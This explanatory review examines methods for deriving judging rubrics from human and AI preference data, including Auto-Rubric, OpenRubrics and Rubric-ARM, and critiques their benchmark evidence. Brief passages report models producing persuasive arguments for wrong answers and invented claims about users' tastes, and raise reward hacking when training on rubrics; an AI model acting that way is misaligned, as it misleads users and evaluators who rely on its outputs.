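Human raters ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. Three LLMs that did the same tasks, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.7, ticked it more than 90% of the time. Both groups chose it (option 1) significantly more often than the random phrase (option 5). They also chose a phrase from the same category (option 4) more often than the random one.

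These controls show that raters weren't accepting every reason. They also partly address the concern that broad categories are easy to match. If "clarity" fitted every pair equally well, phrases from the right category would have done no better than random ones. A random phrase could belong to the right category by chance, which would make the measured difference too small.

But many of the control phrases were easy to reject. One question asked for three concise statements true of both cars and computers, and one option praised a concise explanation of a sonnet's theme. GPT-4o's reason had an advantage simply because GPT-4o had read the pair of responses. The controls also don't show whether a reason separates them. A rater could tick "clear explanation" even if the losing response was just as clear.

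Raters ticked "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time, and Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences. The figure can't support this conclusion, because people tend to choose from whatever list they see. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Only 8% of those who heard five options named something else, but 43% of those who answered in their own words gave an answer outside those five. Raters in the preference study saw five specific phrases, not the 21 categories, and could tick as many as they liked. Asking them for reasons in their own words, then sorting the answers into the categories, would have tested coverage better.

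### The test within and across topics

The claim that the categories are general rests on two further comparisons, in which the control phrase comes from the same topic. Otherwise, raters would prefer a phrase about code to one about poetry on any programming question, whatever the phrases' categories. Even with the same topic, raters preferred GPT-4o's reason (option 1 compared with option 3) and phrases from the same category (option 2 compared with option 3). Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the same categories are useful in every topic.

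But these results combine all the topics, and some topics have very few pairs. Food and agriculture accounts for 0.55% of the pairs, or about five of the 1,000 human tasks if the team sampled topics in proportion. The team also drew the categories from the same topics it tested them on. Extracting categories with one topic left out, then testing them on that topic, would show whether they apply to new topics.

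Even if the same categories apply everywhere, their importance varies by topic. GPT-4o almost never gave humour or engagement as a reason for conversations about computer science and AI, but it gave both more often than average for the arts and humanities. Meanings can also vary. In computer science, for example, "concise" often refers to short code. A general rubric would therefore need different weights, and perhaps different wording, for different topics.

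### Plausible reasons after the fact

The raters were explaining choices that other people had made. They read in their instructions that "most people" preferred the marked response and had to say why they thought so, although each label recorded only one visitor's vote. Their answers show that GPT-4o's reasons sound plausible to other people, but not that those reasons influenced the visitors' votes.

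Asking the visitors for their reasons would have helped, but people can be wrong about why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

In the paper's own experiment, fifty people each made 20 choices between chatbot responses. After four of these choices, the screen showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They objected to only 9% of these swaps. In 21% of cases, they justified the choice with something from the response they had rejected, and in another 35.5% they gave vague praise such as "Good response. I like it". But 34.5% of the justifications described the response they had actually chosen, so stated reasons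 aren't entirely invented.

Model-written explanations can also be persuasive when they are wrong. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had people rate answers to common-sense questions on a five-point scale. When GPT-4o argued for a wrong answer, the answer's average rating rose by almost half a point. Arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' ratings, perhaps because defending something obvious made people doubt it.

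In Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues' *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations. Explanations by a model that knew nothing about the user's viewing history or how the recommender worked got the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, even though the model had to invent any claims about the user's tastes. Explanations based only on the recommender's actual path to the recommendation scored lowest, at 3.12. They were also the shortest, and longer explanations generally scored higher.

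People may even prefer a description of their own preferences that predicts their choices no better than the alternative. In one version of the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants confirmed or removed a model's guesses about their tastes. They clearly preferred the resulting summary to one made without their feedback, but it didn't improve predictions of their choices. With moral dilemmas, the same kind of feedback raised prediction accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

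Vodrahalli and colleagues' controls can't rule out this problem, because they vary only the reason, not the winner. The team could have told GPT-4o and the raters that the losing response had won. If raters had accepted about 70% of those reasons as well, the original result would show little about why people chose. Another solution is to hide the choice from the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a model give reasons for choosing each of two options, turned the reasons into ten dimensions and tested them on held-out choices. The dimensions predicted choices better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 points for films.

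Other analyses of Chatbot Arena suggest that GPT-4o's reasons leave out important influences. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest preference was against refusals, but none of the 21 categories covers refusals. In Feedback Forensics, structured formatting had the highest strength of the traits reported for the site, while GPT-4o mentioned organization in only 2.9% of pairs. The studies used data from different periods, which may explain some of the gap. But GPT-4o may also have credited "thoroughness" or "clarity" when a visitor simply liked a longer answer with headings.

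### One site in 2023

The controls don't address the reliance on a single platform, because every control phrase came from the same dataset. Engineering, computer science and AI account for 37% of the conversations. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that clarity and accuracy are so common partly because of this technical focus and the many weak models on the site. With current models, both answers are more often clear and correct, so other qualities would probably decide more of the choices.

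The list also can't show whether people prefer the same qualities in other datasets. Movva and colleagues found that some qualities, such as an informal tone, made responses more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another.

### Rankings and training by category

Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked models within a category by calculating Elo ratings from only the pairs in that category. GPT-4 came first overall but third for conciseness, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and the small model Alpaca 13B. PaLM 2 was sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness. The paper's rankings include Claude 3.5 models, which didn't exist when LMSYS collected the data. LMSYS lists Claude-v1, so the Claude 3.5 names are probably wrong.

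A pair counts towards the conciseness rating only if GPT-4o attributed the win to conciseness. Models that write short answers will therefore tend to do well, and the ranking doesn't show whether they are concise when users want them to be.

The team also fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2 7B and Ministral 8B, separately on each category's preference pairs. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. An LLM judge then checked the models' responses to held-out prompts against three desired and three undesired criteria for each category.

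Training on the "concise" pairs shortened responses by about 60%, so that category captures a real difference between winning and losing responses. The paper reports significant improvement for nearly 40% of the preferences, but its results list gains in only 14 of the 42 combinations of model and category, or a third, and losses in three. Engagement and humour improved in both models, while accuracy didn't change significantly in either. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that their training method suits style better than facts, and that some categories had too few pairs. But a shortage of pairs can't explain why Ministral's score fell for clarity, the largest category.

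## Auto-Rubric: a general rubric from 70 preference pairs

Vodrahalli and colleagues had GPT-4o explain why each winning response had won, but they didn't test whether a judge given only the explanation would pick that response. Auto-Rubric, a method from researchers at Alibaba and Ant Group, includes such a test. A language model writes criteria for a preference pair and revises them until a judge that reads them picks the labelled winner. Auto-Rubric then reduces the criteria from many pairs to one short rubric for all kinds of prompts.

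Xie and colleagues first described the method in *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which they later revised and retitled *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. Their main claim is that 70 preference pairs are enough to extract a general rubric. With a rubric from that many pairs, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, judged responses more accurately than some reward models trained on far more data. Xie and colleagues explain this by assuming that the criteria behind people's preferences stay much the same across prompts.

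### From single pairs to five headings

The program works through the pairs in batches of ten. For each pair, a model reads the prompt, both responses and the label, and writes a few criteria that favour the preferred response. A judge reads the criteria and the two responses without the label, and picks one. If it picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, for up to ten rounds. Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, both writes the criteria and acts as the judge.

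Many of the resulting criteria are useless for any other prompt. ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing models, gives an example in the documentation it publishes with the code. The criterion is that the better answer traces a fault in a rotated chessboard pattern to unrotated texture coordinates.

After each batch, the program therefore adds the new criteria to those it has kept and selects a varied subset of them all. It stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after seven batches, which used 70 of the 4,626 available pairs. A model then condenses the roughly 60 remaining criteria into five headings, each with four or five specific checks. Xie and colleagues did this once with HelpSteer3, which people labelled, and once with UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled.

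| Headings from HelpSteer3 | Headings from UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and consistency | Factual accuracy and domain knowledge |
| Adherence to the prompt's requirements | Fulfilment of explicit requirements |
| Clarity and structure | Clarity and logical organisation |
| Comprehensive and coherent coverage | Depth and relevance to the context |
| Fidelity to narrative and context | Ethical responsibility and fit with the user |

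One check under the HelpSteer3 headings is "Use clear structure (headings, numbered steps, or bullets) that mirrors the task". One from UltraFeedback is "Do not accept false premises uncritically". Under the HelpSteer3 rubric, a response should have both "concise, non-redundant wording" and "sufficient depth". The rubric has no weights, so the judge has to decide which matters more for each prompt.

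The first version of the paper lists much narrower checks for HelpSteer3. Under one of them, the judge should expect "Steamboat Willie" and not "My Old Kentucky Home" for questions about early cartoons with synchronised sound. Another is about students at Hogwarts. The later version lists general checks, yet 31 of the 32 benchmark scores that appear in both versions are identical. A new rubric would almost certainly have changed more of them, so it is unclear which wording Xie and colleagues tested.

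### What the check on the source pair lets through

The check removes criteria that fail on the pair they came from, but a criterion can pass even if it wasn't the reason for anyone's choice. In the first four of the ten invented pairs, for example, a judge told to pick the longer response would recover the labels as reliably as one told to pick the more accurate response. Inverse Constitutional AI tests each candidate on many other pairs, which gives a poor criterion more chances to fail.

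A criterion can also pass because it contains the answer. The check about "Steamboat Willie" will always favour the response that names the right cartoon, but it can't help with other questions. The judge may also have preferred the labelled winner without any criteria.

Revision can turn a mistaken label into a criterion. If annotators preferred the worse response, the model keeps rewriting its criteria until they justify that choice. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs whose label the criteria recovered rose from 86.1% in the first round to 95.8% in the last. On UltraFeedback, it rose from 93.9% to 99.2%. People labelled HelpSteer3 and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's labels are more consistent. Some of the improvement on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from criteria that justify inconsistent labels.

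Revision did improve the final rubric, however. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, a rubric built from unrevised criteria scored 79.8% on RewardBench 2 and 86.1% on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. With revision, it scored 82.3% and 88.1%. The team also tried revision without showing the model the failed criteria. The resulting rubric scored 82.0% on RewardBench 2, only about five questions fewer than the full method, but 85.8% on RM-Bench, slightly worse than no revision. Showing the model the failed criteria therefore seems to have helped only on RM-Bench.

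### Choosing criteria by their variety

To select a varied subset, the program turns each criterion into an embedding and measures how widely the embeddings spread. The measure, called the coding rate, comes from Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*. Auto-Rubric uses this version:

C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (n ε²))

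Here n is the number of criteria, and E contains their embeddings, one per column. EᵀE is a table of the similarity between each pair of criteria. If each embedding has length 1, a criterion has similarity 1 with itself or an exact duplicate, and 0 with an unrelated criterion. The identity matrix I adds 1 to each diagonal entry. The determinant, det, is smaller when the criteria are more alike. The tolerance ε controls how finely the measure distinguishes between embeddings.

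Xie and colleagues set ε to 0.5, so 1/ε² is 4. For one criterion, the determinant is 1 + 4 = 5, and half its natural logarithm is 0.805. For two criteria, n is 2, so the 4 is divided by 2. Each diagonal entry is then 1 + 2 = 3, and each of the other two entries is twice the similarity between the criteria.

| Set of criteria | Determinant | Coding rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 5 | 0.805 | |
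| The same, plus an exact duplicate | 3 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 5 | 0.805 | 0 |
| The same, plus one with similarity 0.8 | 3 × 3 − 1.6 × 1.6 = 6.44 | 0.931 | 0.127 |
| The same, plus an unrelated one | 3 × 3 − 0 × 0 = 9 | 1.099 | 0.294 |

The program repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the rate most. This keeps the list from filling with versions of one idea, which can happen with Inverse Constitutional AI's ranking.

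But the preference labels don't appear in the formula, so a criterion that favours the wrong response in most other pairs can still be selected if its meaning is unusual. The "Steamboat Willie" check would probably add more to the coding rate than a sensible second criterion about accuracy, because it resembles nothing else in the pool.

Yu and colleagues wanted a measure that would also work on unlabelled data, so it "should not depend explicitly on class labels". When labels are available, their full method subtracts the coding rate within each class from the rate for the whole dataset, which rewards features that separate the classes. Auto-Rubric keeps only the rate for the whole dataset. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a method for judging generated images, does use the labels at this stage, fitting a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the criteria. It then drops the criteria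 that contribute little and weights the rest.

Choosing criteria for variety still worked better than choosing them at random. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 75.6% without a rubric, 79.1% with randomly chosen criteria, and 82.3% with criteria chosen for variety. On RM-Bench, the corresponding scores were 85.7%, 86.8%, and 88.1%. Randomly chosen criteria therefore gave about half of the total improvement. These comparisons don't show whether choosing criteria for variety works better than choosing them for accuracy on other preference pairs.

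### Why the process stops so early

Xie and colleagues take the early stop as confirmation that a very small share of the data contains the core criteria behind people's preferences. But the formula itself partly explains the early stop. With embeddings of length 1 and a tolerance of 0.5, the coding rate cannot exceed 2, no matter how many criteria the set contains. Ten completely unrelated criteria reach 1.68. The 43rd unrelated criterion adds less than 0.002, the threshold below which the program counts a batch as adding almost nothing.

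Suppose every new pair produced one criterion unrelated to the earlier ones, and the program kept them all. The gain from a batch of ten pairs would fall below the threshold at the fifteenth batch, and the program would stop after 160 pairs. It would appear to have found all the criteria even though every pair was still producing a new one.

The actual run stopped after 70 pairs, so the criteria must have overlapped somewhat. Some of that overlap may come from their wording, since one model wrote them all from the same prompt.

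The original formula would level off much later, because Yu and colleagues multiply the similarity term by d, the number of dimensions in each embedding. Auto-Rubric leaves this factor out. With 1,024 dimensions and the same tolerance, the 43rd unrelated criterion would add about 1.8 under the original formula, rather than 0.002. The early stop is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences depend on only a few criteria.

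### Four benchmarks and six judges

Xie and colleagues tested the two rubrics on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Many of the items in these benchmarks test whether a judge recognises a correct or safe answer. A good score therefore shows that a rubric helps the judge find better answers, but not necessarily that it describes what ordinary users prefer.

The judge voted ten times on each RewardBench 2 question, five times on RewardBench and JudgeBench, and once on RM-Bench. The competing methods used the same number of votes, so extra votes don't explain Auto-Rubric's lead over them. In a separate test on RewardBench 2, the judge scored six to seven points higher with the rubric than without it, with anywhere from one to 30 votes.

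The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks, in per cent.

| Judge | No rubric | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric, from HelpSteer3 | Auto-Rubric, from UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.84 | 84.45 | 84.60 | 84.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.95 | 85.55 | 84.57 | 85.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.47 | 83.54 | 86.26 | 85.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.04 | 89.15 | 89.30 | 89.10 |

Both Auto-Rubric rubrics improved every judge's average. But with Qwen3-8B, Inverse Constitutional AI did almost as well as the HelpSteer3 rubric and slightly better than the UltraFeedback one. With Qwen3-14B, Inverse Constitutional AI beat the HelpSteer3 rubric by a point.

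Auto-Rubric had a clearer advantage over Inverse Constitutional AI with Qwen3-32B, but nearly all of it came from JudgeBench. On that benchmark, the judge scored 80.9% with Auto-Rubric's HelpSteer3 rubric, 75.7% on its own, and 70.9% with Inverse Constitutional AI. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the 10-point difference between the two methods is 35 pairs. On each of the other three benchmarks, the methods were within a point of each other, and Inverse Constitutional AI was slightly ahead on RewardBench 2.

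The criteria also helped judges from other companies. GPT-4o averaged 79.30% with the HelpSteer3 rubric and 76.21% with Inverse Constitutional AI, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 88.85% and 87.75%. In the first version of the paper, a rubric written by Qwen3-32B raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 72.0% to 79.0%, while one GPT-4o wrote itself raised it only to 74.5%. Xie and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B to write the rubrics because its rubrics worked best with other judges. But they made this choice using RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, so their final scores on those benchmarks may be slightly too high.

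A rubric can raise a judge's average accuracy across benchmarks while lowering its accuracy on one of them. The HelpSteer3 rubric lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on RM-Bench from 87.7% to 83.2%, while the UltraFeedback rubric raised it to 88.7%. A developer who reuses a rubric with a new judge would need to test that combination.

How Auto-Rubric compares with trained reward models depends on which ones are included. The paper's first version highlights Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which averages 81.98%, and reports that Auto-Rubric had the top score on all four benchmarks. The later version includes stronger reward models. The best of these averages 90.93%, more than six points above Qwen3-8B with either rubric and also above the much larger Qwen3-235B.

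### Human and AI labels

With Qwen3-8B, the rubric from human labels averaged 84.60% and the one from GPT-4's labels averaged 84.42%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the method finds fundamental patterns in both kinds of data. The rubrics' headings seem to support this, since both sets cover accuracy, instructions, clarity and depth.

But Qwen3-32B wrote both rubrics, and the model's existing preferences may have shaped them. In the first version, the prompt for writing criteria suggests factual correctness, depth of reasoning, clarity, completeness, style and helpfulness, several of which closely match the final headings. The prompt for organising the criteria tells the model to write headings that are necessary for all queries. The model might have produced a similar rubric from almost any set of preference pairs.

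Two comparisons would help to settle this. In one, the same model would write a rubric without seeing any pairs. In the other, it would use pairs with reversed labels, as Findeis and colleagues did. If the method learns from the data, reversed labels should produce a very different rubric.

The later version includes a partial substitute, a widely used hand-written judging prompt from the MT-Bench benchmark that lists general qualities such as accuracy and depth. With this prompt, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.99%, barely better than with no rubric, and Qwen3-32B did worse than with no rubric. Naming a few good qualities therefore doesn't explain Auto-Rubric's advantage, which could come from what it learned from the pairs or simply from more detailed instructions.

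### Where the rubric helped most

The first version reports Qwen3-32B's RM-Bench results by subject. In the benchmark's hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one, so a judge that rewards length or formatting will tend to pick the wrong one.

| Subject | All pairs, no rubric | All pairs, with rubric | Hard pairs, no rubric | Hard pairs, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
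| Chat | 70.4% | 77.0% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Maths | 89.3% | 91.9% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Code | 74.9% | 77.0% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| Safety, should refuse | 94.7% | 96.6% | 91.6% | 95.2% |
| Safety, should answer | 85.4% | 85.4% | 68.6% | 72.6% |

On the hard chat pairs, the judge was right 37% of the time without the rubric, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and 51% of the time with it. This improvement is good evidence that the rubric does more than reward length and formatting, even though two of its five headings favour structure and comprehensive coverage. However, even with the rubric, the judge did only about as well as guessing on these pairs.

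On RewardBench 2, the rubric raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 77.1% to 87.5% on safety and from 65.7% to 74.5% on factual questions. These two areas account for most of the overall gain. The largest increase, from 56.9% to 82.4%, was on a much smaller set of questions that each have several correct answers. In maths, accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.3%, perhaps because a judge needs to work out the answer and general advice doesn't help it do that.

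Most of the improvement came from the five headings. Without the specific checks, they raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 75.6% to 80.8%, while the full rubric raised it to 82.3%. With the same criteria in an unstructured list, accuracy was 81.1%. On RM-Bench, accuracy was 87.6% with the headings alone and 88.1% with the full rubric.

### Coverage and accuracy of each heading

Xie and colleagues also tested the five HelpSteer3 headings one at a time. The last column shows how much the whole rubric's accuracy fell when they removed each heading.

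| Heading | Coverage | Criterion accuracy | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.4 points |
| Adherence to the prompt | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 points |
| Clarity | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.1 points |
| Comprehensiveness | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.8 points |
| Narrative fidelity | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.7 points |

The judge nearly always found a difference between the responses, but no heading matched the labels much more than two thirds of the time. Comprehensiveness scores highest on the Feedback Forensics strength measure, at 0.31, ahead of clarity at 0.30 and factual accuracy at 0.23. This resembles the MultiPref results, where verbosity was the strongest trait, and again it is unclear whether annotators rewarded fuller content or just length.

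The coverage of narrative fidelity looks surprisingly high, since this heading concerns tone, character and consistency with an established setting, which shouldn't matter for most ordinary questions. HelpSteer3's general pairs may include a lot of fiction and role play. Alternatively, the judge may have decided which response was better overall and given that answer under every heading. The second explanation would also explain the near-total coverage of clarity and comprehensiveness. In a later audit of six methods, Roy and colleagues found that another method's criteria applied most widely across prompts, but judges predicted preferences best with Auto-Rubric's criteria.

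The effect of removing a heading is hard to reconcile with the benchmark results. Removing the clarity heading lowered the score by 7.1 points, more than the whole rubric added to Qwen3-32B on any of the four benchmarks. The code in ModelScope's documentation uses HelpSteer3's own validation pairs for this analysis by default, and a rubric extracted from HelpSteer3 may well have a larger effect on those pairs. Removing one heading may also disrupt how the judge uses the other four.

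### What "70 pairs" leaves out

The 70 pairs are only the data used to write the rubric, and the judge that applies it was trained on far more. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest Qwen3 models went through four further stages of training after learning from general text, and the smaller ones learned from the outputs of larger ones. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B already averaged 81.84% on the benchmarks, about the same as the Skywork reward model built on a Qwen3 model of the same size. The 70 pairs can therefore account for at most the 2.8 points gained by adding the rubric.

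A fair comparison of resources would also include the larger model that wrote the criteria. A developer who has a capable judge can use Auto-Rubric to avoid much of the labelling. But the result doesn't show that someone could learn a general standard of quality from 70 choices alone.

The model may also have received more information than the pairs' labels. In the first version, the prompt includes human experts' written comments on each pair and an instruction to read them carefully. HelpSteer3 has at least three annotators per pair, so 70 pairs come with at least 210 short justifications. A dataset with only "chosen" and "rejected" labels might produce a weaker rubric.

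Turning pairs into criteria was more useful than showing the pairs to the judge directly. When Xie and colleagues put five example pairs in the prompt instead of a rubric, average accuracy fell for all four Qwen judges. Qwen3-8B dropped from 81.84% to 79.32%.

### Training models with the rubric

A rubric that ranks existing answers well may still lead to reward hacking when a model trains on it, so the later version includes an experiment with direct preference optimization. Xie and colleagues evaluated the trained model under style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of its answers. Without this adjustment, a model trained on a rubric with headings for structure and comprehensive coverage could appear to improve just by writing longer answers with more bullet points. However, the researchers copied the results for the competing methods from another paper, so any difference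 could come from how the two teams trained or tested their models as well as from the rubric.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to image generation and editing, and compares training with and without a rubric. For each of about 100 preference pairs, a model writes five candidate rubrics. A second call checks whether each rubric leads to the labelled preference, and a third revises those that fail, up to five times. A model then combines the verified rubrics into one, with headings such as lighting, texture and text legibility.

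The paper describes the check as "a weak safeguard against self-reinforcing errors", and its figures support that description. About 87% of the rubrics passed without revision, and the program discarded fewer than 4%. Most of the final rubric's quality must therefore come from the model that wrote the candidates.

The rubric increased three judges' agreement with human choices between images by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points on four tests. It did much less to correct their bias towards images in a particular position. On one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91.7% of the time with the images in their original order and 61.5% with the order reversed. The rubric reduced this 30.2-point gap only to 27.8 points. Adding examples chosen by people, each with a written reason for the preference, reduced it to 8.9 points.

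The results for different numbers of candidate rubrics are also a reason for caution about early saturation. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, accuracy rose from 69.8% with one candidate per pair to 70.2% with five, 72.1% with ten and 74.4% with 20, the largest number tested. Images may need more criteria than text, but a measure of variety could level off before the judge stops benefiting from more candidates.

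In the training experiments, an image generator produced two images for each prompt and learned from the judge's choice between them. The table shows results with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects, TIIF tests how well the generator follows instructions, and GEdit-Bench scores edited images.

| Test | Before training | Trained without the rubric | Trained with the rubric |
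|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| TIIF | 71.09 | 75.69 | 76.85 |
| GEdit-Bench | 7.54 | 7.79 | 7.85 |

About four fifths of the improvement on these tests came from training on the judge's choices without any rubric. The rubric added a smaller gain, which also appeared with the other two judges. As with Qwen3-8B's scores on text, most of the performance came from what the judge had already learned.

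## OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM: models that write a rubric for each prompt

Auto-Rubric gives a judge the same five headings for every prompt. A heading such as "adherence to the prompt's requirements" applies to almost any request, but the judge still has to work out what a particular prompt requires. Another approach is to train a model to write new criteria for each prompt. These criteria only have to work for that prompt, because the model's skill at writing them carries over to new prompts.

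*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extracted rubrics from preference pairs and used them to train a pair of models called Rubric-RM. One model writes a rubric for a prompt, and the other uses that rubric to choose between two responses.

### Writing rubrics by contrast

GPT-4.1-Mini writes the rubrics for the training data. It reads a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, and follows three steps.

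1. It lists everything the prompt explicitly asks for, such as a length or a format. These criteria are hard rules.
2. It notes specific reasons why the preferred response is better, for example that it correctly calls Zeus a myth.
3. It turns each of these observations into a principle that could apply in any field. A criterion that still mentions a particular name, fact or topic is invalid.

Liu and colleagues call this contrastive rubric generation. A model could write the hard rules from the prompt alone, so the preference pair is mainly useful for writing the principles.

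A judge then reads the rubric and both responses without the label, and picks one. If it picks the rejected response, the program drops the rubric. This label-consistency filter resembles Auto-Rubric's check on the source pair, but the model doesn't get a second attempt at writing the rubric. The method also accepts longer ranked lists of responses. For these, the program keeps a rubric if the judge gets at least half of the possible pairs right, and keeps only the pairs the judge got right. The paper describes the writer and the judge at this stage as the same model, but its list of settings gives Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge.

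One copy of Qwen3-8B learns to generate the surviving rubrics from the prompt alone, and another learns to judge pairs of responses with them. The judge first finds the most important rule it can check objectively, then goes through the remaining criteria and gives a verdict. Because the rubric generator takes only the prompt as input at test time, one rubric can be used for any number of responses to the same prompt.

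The pairs come from six existing datasets. UltraFeedback, Magpie, Skywork-Preference and a set of instruction-following tasks provide general material, while MegaScience and Medical-o1 cover science and medicine. Many of the labels come from models or programs, although the paper often calls them human preferences. GPT-4's scores determine the labels in UltraFeedback, and programs check which responses obey the instructions in the instruction-following tasks. For science and medicine, several small models answered each question, and two reward models chose the best and worst answers.

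*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later method that builds on the dataset, reports that the dataset has about 35,600 samples. It lists slightly different sources, including HelpSteer3, so it may have used an earlier version.

### One prompt and its rubric

One test prompt asks for a vivid description of a unique character in fewer than two paragraphs. Rubric-RM's writer produced eight criteria for it, which are slightly reworded here.

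| Hard rules | Principles |
|---|---|
| Describes a vivid, unique character | Appeals to the senses |
| Uses strong imagery and creative language | Uses original expressions |
| Has fewer than two paragraphs | Keeps a consistent tone |
| | Stays cohesive and focused |
| | Avoids unnecessary elaboration |

Two other judges preferred a response that spanned several paragraphs and contained what looks like a stray quiz question. Rubric-RM chose the single-paragraph response because the other one broke the third hard rule.

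That rule came from the prompt. The judge didn't need any of the principles, which would suit almost any piece of creative writing. The first two hard rules also require subjective judgment, although the method reserves hard rules for objective requirements. In this example, the rubric mainly helps by making the judge check a requirement it might otherwise overlook.

### Where the gains come from

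Liu and colleagues tested Rubric-RM on ten sets of preference pairs, most of them from benchmarks for general chat or instruction-following. The strongest comparison model of similar size was RM-R1-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a judgment.

| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with rubrics it writes itself, no extra training | 57.7% |
| RM-R1-7B | 61.7% |
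| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no rubric | 64.9% |
| Rubric-RM, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with GPT-4.1-Mini's rubrics | 71.3% |

The "8.4%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the gap of 8.4 percentage points between Rubric-RM and RM-R1-7B. More than three quarters of it comes from five tests of instruction-following, where a rubric that restates the prompt can do well. On HelpSteer3, where people chose the better response, the gap was only 1.8 points (67.0% versus 65.2%). On RM-Bench's chat questions, which test whether a judge can ignore length and formatting, it was 1.5 points.

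Rubric-RM scored 12.4 points higher than the untrained Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues credit the contrastive rubrics and the filter, but they trained the judge as well as the rubric writer, so this comparison doesn't show how much each part contributed. The Gemini result is better evidence of the effect of rubrics alone, since the judge stayed the same. Rubrics raised Gemini's average by 6.4 points, though its accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

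The team trained a medical version on the scientific part of the data and tested it on HealthBench. It reached 68.3%, compared with 66.9% for the better of two RM-R1-7B models and 51.8% for an untrained Qwen3-8B writing its own rubrics. Training in a specialised field clearly helped, but the medical labels came from two reward models. The principles in those rubrics therefore describe what the reward models scored highly, which may differ from what physicians would look for.

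### Training the writer and judge in turn

Rubric-RM's two models learn by imitation. The writer learns to produce rubrics like GPT-4.1-Mini's, whether or not they help this particular judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a paper from the ICML conference, trained both models directly on preference accuracy. Their method, Rubric-ARM, comes from largely the same team and starts with the same kind of imitation. It then pursues a single goal:

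maximise P(o = o*)

Here o* is the label and o is the judge's choice after reading the prompt, the two responses and a rubric from the writer. A rubric earns a reward of 1 if the judge picks the preferred response with it and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to supply a correct rubric. The writer generates six rubrics for each prompt, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely.

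Rubric-ARM alternates between training the judge and training the rubric writer, holding one model fixed while it trains the other. If both trained at the same time, each would have to adapt to a model that kept changing. A good rubric might get no reward because the judge had just changed, and the writer would learn to avoid such rubrics. Each cycle trains the judge first, using one saved rubric per pair, and then trains the writer to produce rubrics that help that judge. The cycle runs three times.

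Xu and colleagues justify this order by calculating how noisy the updates are:

variance for the judge = p(1 − p) × ‖u_j‖²

variance for the writer = E[p(1 − p) × ‖u_r‖²] + Var(p × u_r)

In these formulas, p is the chance that the judge is right with a given rubric. The vector u_j is the change that would make the judge's correct answer more likely, and u_r is the change that would make the writer's rubric more likely. Both lines include the noise from a judge that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The writer has an extra term because it tries different rubrics, which vary in how well they work and pull the updates in different directions.

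The proof that the writer's updates are noisier also requires u_r not to be much smaller than u_j. For example, if the judge is right 70% of the time and the extra term is half its maximum, u_r must be at least 68% the size of u_j. Xu and colleagues consider this likely because the two models write texts of similar length.

The calculation supports training the judge first, but it doesn't show that training both at once would fail, which the paper doesn't test. The paper does test training the writer first. Average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.4%, mostly because accuracy on one test of precise instruction-following dropped from 41.9% to 24.4%. On HelpSteer3, training the writer first did two points better.

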